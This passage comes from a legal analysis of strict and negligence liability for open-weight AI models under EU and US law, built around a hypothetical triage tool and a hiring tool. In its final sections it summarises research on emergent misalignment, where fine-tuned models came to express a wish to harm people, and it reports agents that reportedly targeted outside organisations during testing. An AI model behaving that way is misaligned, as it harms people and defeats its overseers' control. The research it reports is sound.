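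C has never sold the tool, but it is the manufacturer because it developed the tool for its own use. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. C did put the tool into service, which means using a product for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Being a public hospital would probably not help C, because Recital 26 includes products made for a service "financed by public funds". The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in Veedfald (2001), where a faulty fluid had ruined a Danish patient's donor kidney. A hospital pharmacy had made the fluid for use within the same public hospital group, and the Court held that the hospitals' owner could still be liable.

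If C had bought a finished tool and run it unchanged, it would be a user, and the patient could claim against C only under other law, such as negligence. Because C downloaded a free model and built the tool itself, it takes on strict liability that a vendor would otherwise carry. A hospital comparing the costs of building and buying should therefore include insurance against this liability.

She still has to show that the tool was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. One missed heart attack may not be enough, since nurses miss them too. But courts also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so, and a tool for finding urgent patients arguably has that purpose. A warning in the model card that the model can make mistakes would not make a defective tool safe.

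B's liability depends on the source of the fault. If B's training examples included few women with unusual symptoms, B supplied a defective component and is liable alongside C. If C's prompt instructed the model to treat jaw pain as a dental problem, B can argue in its defence that the fault lies in the design of C's product. A has a stronger version of this defence because it released a general model, which B and C turned into a triage tool. To hold A liable, the patient would have to identify a fault in the base model, and A may have released the weights too early for the new rules to apply.

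If the court finds both B and C liable, the patient can collect the whole €200,000 from C. C can then try to recover B's share, which under the German bill would depend mainly on how much each contributed to the damage. If C cannot find the person behind B's user name, C bears the loss. In the Colorado example, where each company might owe only its own share, the rejected job applicant would have borne it instead.

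The table applies the same rules to other arrangements, assuming that the new rules cover all the products.

| How the tool came about | Who is strictly liable to the patient |
|---|---|
| A non-profit publishes weights and a firm sells a tool built on them | The firm |
| A company publishes weights commercially and a firm sells a tool built on them | The firm, and the company if its weights made the tool defective |
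| C builds its own tool on a non-profit's weights | C |
| C buys a finished tool and runs it unchanged | The seller |
| C buys a finished tool and substantially modifies it | C, unless the damage comes from a part it did not change; the seller for defects the tool already had |

### Getting the evidence

The patient knows only that she waited too long. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order C to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs, prompts and test results. C may have to compile a new document and present it in a form she can understand. Covington reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order new documents based on existing information, whereas Finland's lets courts decide only how C presents the evidence it has. Neither draft seems likely to let a court order C to rerun its tool on a thousand past heart patients, though the results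 might be the most useful evidence.

A defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, so C cannot hand over B's training examples if B never shared them. The Directive also does not harmonise disclosure by third parties. The patient therefore has a reason to sue A and B as well as C, even if C can pay, because as defendants they would have to disclose the evidence they hold.

Several presumptions make her case easier, although C can rebut each of them. A court must presume that the tool was defective if C fails to disclose the evidence, if she shows an obvious malfunction, or if the tool breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. It must presume that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If proof is still excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.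 Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a reason for such difficulty, and she does not have to explain how the model works. She may have to prove even less in Finland and Sweden, whose drafts use milder wording than "excessive difficulties" (Reed Smith).

*The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) includes the AI Act among the laws whose breach leads to a presumption of defect. From December 2027, the Act's data duty applies to C's triage system, and C may be unable to meet it. If a court decided that this duty protects patients from injury, C's failure to meet it would lead to that presumption in the patient's lawsuit. C could try to rebut the presumption with its own tests.

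C could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it started using the tool. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what C knew. Because anyone can test open weights, C would struggle to show that a bias against women with jaw pain was undiscoverable. Finland's draft does not allow this defence.

### Nothing for the rejected applicant or borrower

Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of private data. Recital 24 rules out liability for discrimination, invasion of privacy and pure economic loss (a loss of money that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data).

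An applicant who missed out on a €45,000-a-year job because C's model marked down her career gap therefore cannot claim the lost pay under the Directive. A borrower who had to take a more expensive loan elsewhere cannot recover the extra interest either. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand are likewise strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

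A rejected applicant might still have a claim if the rejection made her clinically depressed, because the Directive covers that type of damage. She could then claim income lost through the illness. But she would also have to show that the ranking tool was unsafe, not merely unfair. People expect a triage tool not to endanger their health, but it is much harder to argue that they expect a hiring tool to protect applicants from depression. A court would probably also be reluctant to allow what is in effect a discrimination claim, since legislators excluded discrimination from the Directive.

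Whether A acted commercially therefore makes little difference to hiring and credit. Even if A, B and C all count as manufacturers, none of them owes the applicant or borrower anything under these rules.

### Should a new provider also be a new manufacturer?

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the Directive to use the same concept of substantial modification, so that anyone who changes a model enough to become its provider under the AI Act would also become its manufacturer under the Directive. They would allow small companies simpler compliance procedures but would not reduce their liability.

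The Directive supports part of this. To decide whether a modification is substantial, courts look first to product safety law, which for AI includes the AI Act. A single test would also let a fine-tuner determine once whether it must test a model, document it and pay for any damage the model causes. For whole systems, the two roles already largely coincide, as C's position shows.

For models, the result depends on which test the two laws share. Under the Commission's compute criterion, B almost never becomes a provider. If that criterion also decided who is a manufacturer, B could fine-tune a model on badly labelled emergency records and avoid liability as a modifier because the training took little compute. Hacker and Holweg's test also considers the harm a change might cause, and it would make B both provider and manufacturer. Adopting their one-to-one match between providers and manufacturers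 without their test could leave the patient worse off than having no match.

Courts may not need the match in B's case. The Commission's guidelines on models concern who is a provider, not what makes a product unsafe. If a court finds no threshold in product safety law, it applies the Directive's own test, which is met if the change altered the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen, and also altered or increased the danger. Turning a general model into one that decides who can wait for a doctor would normally meet both conditions. B also developed its version and published it under its own name, which may make it a manufacturer even without the rule on modifications.

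Hacker and Holweg generally would not hold the original developer responsible for risks that arise only from how someone else uses its model, unless, for example, it failed to warn about limitations it knew of. They suggest keeping a copy of the base model so testers can compare its answers with the modified version's. This suits open weights because B and C can both keep the base file.

### Fault-based claims and the directive that never passed

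The Directive leaves other national claims intact. The patient can still sue C for negligence, or for breach of contract if they have one. In an ordinary negligence claim, she would have to show what C did wrong and that it caused her loss, without the help of the Directive's presumptions. The applicant can rely on equality law and, if C broke the GDPR, claim compensation under it for financial and non-material damage.

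The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, without introducing strict liability. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. If the applicant showed that C had skipped a required bias test, for example, a court might have presumed that this led to her low ranking. She would still have had to prove that the ranking cost her the job. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of where the proposal would help.

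The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring it back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to blame the manufacturer. She wants a new act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right disagreed, arguing that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force, and that Europe needs less regulation.

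Kokalari's point about timing is reasonable. The new product liability rules have not started either, and a year or two of cases would show more clearly what is missing. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for a liability law, because its fines do not go to the people harmed. If C breaks the Act when ranking applicants, an authority can punish C, but the applicant still needs another legal basis for compensation.

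A revived proposal might not help her much, though, because the current debate is mostly about other cases. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the calls to revive it followed incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly targeted outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that several members of parliament see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when such experiments go wrong. A law written for that problem would focus on large developers with known addresses, and could easily leave out an employer that runs a small fine-tuned model on its own server and the person who uploaded the model.

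## Who pays under American tort law?

The United States has no equivalent of the Product Liability Directive. If the patient whose jaw pain C's triage tool scored as not urgent lived there, she would sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made law on compensation for injuries. Each state has its own tort law, so the result could depend on where she lived. Many courts take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, non-binding summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an independent body of judges, lawyers and scholars.

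Hospital C is the obvious defendant. Most American courts treat a hospital as providing a service, not selling products, so C would usually not be strictly liable for a tool it built itself, although it would be in the EU. The patient would have to prove that C was careless, for example that it never tested the tool on women with unusual symptoms. If C tested it well, she may lose against C and would then have a reason to sue B and A as makers of a product.

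### Is a file of weights a product?

The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts generally don't treat ideas and information as products. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's contents. But the court suggested that software that fails to produce the right result might be different.

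The leading AI ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily for months, killed himself. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, but she was not prepared to accept that at that stage.

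A triage score fits this test fairly well. The patient never read the score, so her complaint is not about an idea that influenced her, and B's weights performed their one function badly. A can argue more plausibly that its general model only produces text, though a court could answer that C used the model as a working part of a machine.

Giving the weights away for business reasons probably doesn't protect A or B from strict liability, since courts have applied it to free samples. A student who uploads a model as a hobby is not in the business of distributing products, so the patient would have to prove negligence.

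### Bad design and missing warnings

Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Some states also test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in Raine v. OpenAI relies on that test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

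The patient could argue that B should have included more women with unusual symptoms in its training examples. That is a specific and fairly cheap alternative. Against A, she would have to describe a better way to train a general model, which is much harder.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. If B knew that its examples were mostly of men, it should have said so in the model card. But a warning claim fails if a better warning would have made no difference. As Conway noted in Garcia, Florida law bars the claim if the person never read the existing warning. If C's engineers downloaded the weights with a script and never opened the card, B could use this against the patient, who had no chance to read the card either.

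### Is A only the maker of a part?

Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. If the part was sound, its maker is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

B's weights are a defective part if B's training examples made them underrate jaw pain in women. If the mistake came from C's prompt, which B had no role in writing, B's part was sound. A would compare its model to sand or gravel, which cannot have a defective design under the Restatement's comments because any fault lies with whoever chose the wrong material. The comparison is imperfect because A selected the training data and shaped the model's behaviour. But it would be hard to call a general model defective just because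 it was unreliable at emergency triage, a use for which A never offered it.

Garcia's claim against Google involved the second half of this rule. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model, and Google later licensed the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal. Conway found that Garcia had not shown that Google supplied a component if she was alleging only that the startup had used publicly available Google technology like LaMDA's. Conway cited a case in which brand-name drug makers had not supplied a "component" to generic companies that copied their labels. The claim survived because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided computing power without which there would be no product.

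An open-weight developer would certainly quote the passage on publicly available technology, but it may not help much. Weights look much more like a supplied part, because C runs the file that A made, while a company that copies a label or a published method makes its own version. A's stronger defence is that it had no contact with C and so never participated in the integration.

Selling support could weaken that defence. Conway cites an earlier case in which a company helped the carmaker Saturn design car seats, and the court did not count this as substantial participation. A could therefore probably give ordinary help with installing the weights without weakening the defence, but helping C write the triage prompt and choose the cut-off scores might weaken it.

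### When someone else has changed the model

Manufacturers are usually not liable for harm caused by a substantial change that someone else later made to their product. States disagree about whether this applies to changes the manufacturer could foresee. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, even though it knew what the factory was doing. But in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the same court held that a manufacturer may have to warn of the dangers of foreseeable changes.

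A can foresee fine-tuning because it is one of the main reasons people download weights. In New York, A would probably not be liable for the design of B's altered version, but it might have to warn that fine-tuning can undo its safety training. B would have a similar defence if C trained the model further. The defence fails if the fault was already in the base model and survived the fine-tuning.

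### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device normally meets its duty to warn by giving adequate warnings to the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The rule covers only warnings, so it wouldn't protect B if its weights were defectively designed.

Courts developed the rule for products that a professional chooses for a particular patient, so B would have to extend it to cover its model card. No doctor prescribed the triage tool, and the nurse using it has probably never seen the card. If the tool sorts patients before any clinician looks at them, there is no intermediary. A vendor that sold an approved device and trained the nurses to spot its weaknesses would have a much better case. The rule is unlikely to help C, because C is supposed to exercise the medical judgement.

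### What has happened since Garcia

Conway refused to certify an appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)), so no appeals court reviewed her component ruling. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' cases. The ruling is one trial judge's decision that Garcia's allegations, if true, were enough to support the claim. Google denied making any part of the app, and Garcia never had to prove that it did.

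Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes Garcia as extending to chatbots the reasoning courts had applied to the design of social media platforms. That reasoning has already succeeded at trial. In June 2026 a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*).

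The law on chatbots is less settled. A California judge coordinated a group of suits over ChatGPT and paused challenges to the complaints, which delayed a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In October, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

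A Florida pastor filed the suit most like the triage example. He alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. But he used the chatbot himself, not through a hospital.

These cases all concern companies that run a service, can watch how people use it and can change it at any time. The negligence duty Conway found in Garcia depends on the defendant being able to control the risk, and A loses that control when it publishes the weights. A patient could reply that A controlled the risk until then and chose to give up that control. I know of no American ruling on a developer that only published weights, and Garcia is weak evidence either way because Google was so closely involved with the startup.

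### A disclaimer the patient never accepted

The disclaimers in the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which offer the software "as is", are part of an agreement between the developer and whoever uses the weights. The patient never agreed to them, so they don't limit her claim. Under the Third Restatement, such disclaimers have no effect on product liability claims for personal injury, even claims by buyers who accepted them.

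The disclaimer is not much of a warning either. "As is" tells C nothing about jaw pain.

The licence's disclaimer does matter if C pays the patient and then tries to recover money from A or B. A court would probably enforce it if C claimed for its own business losses, such as the cost of replacing the tool. If C asks A or B to contribute to the patient's compensation, enforcement may depend on whether state law lets a general disclaimer waive the right to contribution. The Apache licence also requires anyone who redistributes the software with their own warranty to protect the contributors against claims that result from that warranty. A consultancy that sold C a triage tool with a guarantee might therefore have to protect A.

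### If the developer is abroad or bankrupt

A state court can decide a case against a foreign company only if the company has sufficient contacts with the state. In Asahi Metal v. Superior Court (1987), a Taiwanese tyre-tube maker had settled with an injured motorcyclist and sought repayment from the Japanese company that made the tube's valve. The Supreme Court held that California's courts could not hear that claim, partly because both companies were foreign. An American hospital would have a better argument for jurisdiction, but a Chinese developer could argue that it uploaded a file for the whole world and never targeted Ohio. Even if C won, it would have to collect the money abroad.

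Even a developer that can be sued may have no money left for damages. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits and leaves injured people waiting with the other creditors. Garcia had also sued the founders personally, but owners are usually liable only if they dominated the company and caused the injury by using it for an improper purpose. The owner of B, an honest small firm, would probably not be personally liable, but a hobbyist without a company doesn't have that protection.

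If C was also at fault, whether it has to cover B's missing share depends on whether the state applies joint and several liability.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it was still in the Judiciary Committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*). Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

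The bill does not mention open weights and has no exemption for them. It covers any software or "data system" that uses machine learning to make or support predictions or decisions, which probably includes weights. It applies to distribution as well as sale.

| Situation | Tort law in most states today | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| A's licence allowed B's fine-tuning | A may escape liability if the change caused the injury | A probably remains exposed |
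| The licence disclaims liability | Doesn't bind the patient, but may bind C | Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability are unenforceable, even against C |
| B is insolvent or out of reach | C or the patient bears the loss, depending on the state | C may owe what B would have owed |
| The model costs an applicant a job | Product liability rarely covers lost pay | Financial injury counts as harm, but she must still prove a defect or a breach of duty |
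| A released the weights years ago | The law on old products varies by state | Covers any suit filed after the bill becomes law |

The rule on modified models would give open-weight developers less protection if their licences are permissive. A developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification". But a change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it altered the product's purpose, function or design. A permissive licence authorises almost every change, so A would lose this defence by using one. A developer that banned medical use would be safer, because C's use could then count as intentional misuse, which makes C liable as if it were the developer. The change must also be made by a deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system. B may not be a deployer if it only uploads files, though it would be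 a developer of its own version.

Hospital C's position is unclear. The bill counts someone who builds a system for their own use as a developer, but the strict liability rule covers systems that were defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and C distributes nothing. The clearest risk for C is the stand-in rule in the table. If A is in China and B is known only by a user name, C could owe the patient for A's and B's mistakes as well as its own. The bill would let C reclaim that money from A and B, but this would help little if the court could not reach them.

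Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States before making a system available there, and the attorney general could seek an injunction against those that didn't. This might give C someone to serve with legal papers, but it could also lead foreign developers to block American downloads.

The sponsors argue that liability would make companies design safer systems without the government prescribing how, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary. This works best for a company that earns money from its model and can pay for more testing or insurance. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales to spread the cost over and may stop publishing. The stand-in rule is easier to defend, since C chose the model, can test it, and can insure more easily than the patient can. But a small clinic might sensibly respond by going back to a hosted service from a solvent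 American vendor. An analysis in the National Law Review criticises the bill's retroactive effect, which seems especially harsh for open-weight developers because they cannot withdraw models they published before the rules existed.

### Hacking bills and state law

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when rogue AI agents or others misuse the models (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). That bill would not help the patient, because a wrong triage score is not hacking. Hawley's position is at odds with much of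 his party and the White House (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)), which makes quick passage less likely.

In separate talks on a duty of care, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Blocking a model before release would matter most for open weights, since no one can recall them later. The override could matter more to the patient. If it covered only AI statutes, she would keep her ordinary tort claim, but it might displace Colorado's rule on dividing fault. If it covered tort law too, she could lose her claim against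 A without gaining a federal one.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has drafted a statute that tries to avoid this. He argues that differing state rules on how developers design, train and release models hurt startups and open-source communities. His draft would leave the states in charge of how people use AI and preserve general law, including the common law of torts. A would have one set of rules for its release, while C would still answer to its patients under state law. The main question is whether states could still apply ordinary negligence law to A's release.

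Among state laws, Colorado's act goes furthest in dividing liability between developer and deployer, but only for discrimination. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It makes no exception for open weights. Defendants can still blame one another, because the law allows arguments about causation and comparative fault.

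The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill in July for states that want to adapt their product liability law to frontier models. It defines a "substantial alteration" as a change by someone other than the developer, and part of the test is whether the change materially affects the model's capabilities or behaviour. This definition suits fine-tuning better than the AI LEAD Act's because it depends on the effect of the change rather than on whether a licence allowed it. It would be easier to apply to B, whose fine-tuning may have changed how the model treats women with jaw pain.

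## Can anyone prove which party caused a bad decision?

Colorado's rule on dividing fault and Germany's rule on recovery between manufacturers depend on someone being able to find out where the fault arose. According to *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), it is often unclear whether discrimination comes from the original model, a later modification or misuse. C at least has B's weights and can usually download A's, so it can run both and compare them.

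### Running the same cases on the base model

Hacker and Holweg propose that the parties keep an unmodified copy of the base model, rerun the disputed cases on it, and compare the results with the modified version's. If the base model doesn't produce the harmful result in a statistically significant number of cases, they conclude that the modification caused it and that only the modifier is liable. If it does, the original developer is liable. If the modifier made an existing problem worse, both may be liable for the whole loss.

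They apply a similar test to discrimination, where EU law does not require fault. If A's model had been substantially modified, A would be liable only if the original model produced the same or very similar discriminatory output. B and C could then reclaim from A everything they had paid.

Rerunning a single CV proves little, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can score the same CV differently each time. C can switch this randomness off, but one changed score still doesn't show that the model treats a group differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. It looked at the pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other, since only those reveal a preference.

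The parties also have to rerun the exact base model, because a closely related model may behave differently. In this audit, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted applicants with distinctively Black names 3.0 percentage points more often than those with White names, while Meta's larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap.

The number of pairs tested can decide whether A is liable. Suppose the base model treats the two applicants differently in 6% of pairs and favours the first group in two-thirds of those. In a test of 300 pairs, it favours the first group 12 times and the second 6 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so A is cleared. In a test of 1,000 pairs, the split is 40 to 20, which chance would produce less than one time in fifty, so A is implicated. A therefore has a reason to prefer a small test, since the same model can produce either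 result.

### One ranking, several ways to divide the blame

The figures in this example are invented. C tests its hiring tool on paired applications that differ only in which group the applicant appears to belong to. C starts with A's base model and a plain prompt, then switches to B's fine-tuned version, then adds its own prompt and a stricter cut-off.

| Setup | First group selected | Second group selected | Ratio | Gap in points |
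|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's base model | 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 2 |
| B's fine-tuned version | 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 8 |
| B's version with C's prompt and cut-off | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 10 |

Only the last setup fails the four-fifths rule, so C seems to have caused the failure. But C's lawyer could ask for a fourth test, which runs C's prompt and cut-off on A's base model without B's fine-tuning. Suppose this selects 30% of the first group and 27% of the second, a ratio of 0.90. C's settings then look fairly harmless on their own, as does B's fine-tuning at 0.84. The ratio falls below 0.8 only when the two are combined.

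The ratio fell by 0.29, from 0.96 to 0.67. If the court adds B's change first, B accounts for 0.12 of the drop, or 41%. If it adds C's change first, C accounts for 0.06, which leaves 0.23, or 80%, to B. The party whose change is added last is blamed for the extra harm the two changes cause together. Measuring the gap in percentage points instead of as a ratio gives a different answer again.

| Order of testing | B's share, by ratio | B's share, by points |
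|---|---|---|
| B's change first, then C's | 41% | 75% |
| C's change first, then B's | 80% | 88% |

If a court divided a $100,000 award in these proportions, B could owe from $41,000 to $88,000 on the same evidence. Testing the changes in the order the companies made them favours B only because B came first, though that order is a natural choice. A court could instead average the results from the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, and this gives B 60% by ratio. Averaging treats B and C alike, but no law requires it, and the court would still have to choose between ratios and points.

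Part of the interaction comes from the cut-off alone. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and B's version scores the second group slightly lower, so that 42% of them pass when half of the first group does. If C raises the cut-off until only 30% of the first group pass, about 23% of the second group will. The ratio of pass rates drops from 0.84 to 0.78 although nobody's score has changed, while the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 7. C had to set a cut-off somewhere because its interview slots were limited, and whether its choice made things worse depends on the measure used.

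A more technical method, presented in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025), measures how much a training stage contributed by estimating how the finished model would have behaved without it. This doesn't require retraining the model, and the paper tests it on tasks such as detecting toxic text. The method adds up the estimated effects of individual training steps, an approximation that can miss interactions like the one between B and C. It also needs details of how the weights changed during training, which A and B would have to supply.

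*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) instead proposes dividing responsibility by how far each party's intent shaped the harmful output. A court could then examine evidence other than ratios, such as C's instruction to favour "continuous experience". But knowing that C wanted experienced staff and B wanted to imitate recruiters would not show how much each choice affected the output.

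These disputes matter less where the defendants are jointly and severally liable, because the court only has to find that each contributed. They matter most in places like Colorado, where each company may owe only its own share.

### Does the base model's bias survive?

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Many publish both the pretrained and post-trained versions, so researchers can compare them much as Hacker and Holweg would compare A's model with B's.

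*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models linked pronouns to stereotypical jobs, such as "she" to a nurse. Across 40 occupations, a model's bias before researchers adapted it with prompts had a correlation of at least 0.94 with its bias afterwards. For Mistral and Falcon models, the correlation between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions was above 0.98. These correlations show that the pattern of bias across jobs persisted, but they don't measure the size of the bias. If later training halved the bias for every job, the correlation would still be perfect. Instruction tuning did partly reduce the bias.

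Other experiments also suggest that pretraining has lasting effects on a model's biases. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025), a correction trained on pretrained models also reduced stereotypes in their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had not removed the underlying bias. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning) mainly to pretraining, with a small effect from random variation between training runs.

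Hiring audits show a bigger role for post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, including ten matched pairs of pretrained and post-trained versions, on 177 occupations. Post-training increased the models' preference for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and raised the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The post-trained models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates.

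*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also found that post-training affected age bias. The study asked pretrained and post-trained versions of ten open-weight models to choose between two applicants, with 121,600 requests to each version. The post-trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. IBM's Granite 4 went from no age gap to a 10% gap. But post-training also nearly eliminated gaps of about 7% against Black applicants in Granite 4 and Google's Gemma 3. Later training can therefore add or remove a bias, so a bias in A's model does not prove that B passed it on.

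An unbiased base model doesn't protect B or C either. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes an experiment in which a downstream developer could undo the fairness built into the original model, though its other aims suffered. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that, in models that link images to text, pretraining bias was largely irrelevant to bias in the finished system. That may not apply to language models that rank CVs, but it gives B a reason not to rely on A's audit.

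The hiring audits also show a weakness in the rerun method. Wang and colleagues found that pretrained models barely respond to a candidate's qualifications, and a model that picks almost at random will look unbiased. If B started from A's pretrained version, rerunning the cases on that version would therefore tend to clear A and blame B for almost any bias. Some of that bias could have come from A's pretraining data and appeared only once the model learned to tell a strong CV from a weak one. Bone and colleagues found that in the Olmo models, whose developer published intermediate versions, the training stage that most improved the choice of applicants also introduced the age bias.

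A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune A's model twice, once on B's examples and once on similar examples without the suspected fault. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses matched controls like these to study other harmful behaviour. In the hiring example, B could remove the recruiters' low scores for career gaps, retrain the model and see whether the difference in rankings disappeared. Only B could easily run this test, because only B has the examples.

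### What a small fine-tune changes

B may not have intended any effect on fairness. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models on ordinary conversations, using four methods that change only a few parameters or add a small number of new ones. They tested 235 resulting versions for safety and for bias on nine characteristics, including age and nationality. Under the same methods, Llama was fairly stable, Gemma lost the most safety, and Mistral varied most. Versions that became safer didn't reliably become fairer.

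The fine-tuning method may matter as well as the data, but this is hard to prove. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) examined models that turn CVs and job adverts into lists of numbers so that software can match them. One measure was how similarly a model represented men's and women's biographies within the same profession. The original model scored 0.78, and fine-tuning it with a simple relevant-or-not task lowered the score insignificantly, to 0.76. After distillation it scored 0.60, which looks much worse.

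But when Yadav corrected for differences in how spread out the models' numbers were, the gap became unstable and sometimes reversed. A second test, on stereotypes, supported the finding only for some categories. Yadav also says that an early version of the analysis wrongly treated hundreds of millions of overlapping comparisons as independent, and so reported near certainty for a difference of 0.0046. An expert witness could make the same mistake in court, and the judge might not notice.

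Fine-tuning a model on one subject can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a wish to harm people when answering unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

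Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with 5,400 coding examples each, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned consistently, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. The harmful behaviour usually appeared late in training. Stopping training earlier avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task.

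*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a result closer to lending. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The paper measured general behaviour and honesty, not loan decisions, so it doesn't show that a fine-tuned credit model would treat borrowers badly. It does show that a lender should test more than credit scoring after fine-tuning a model.

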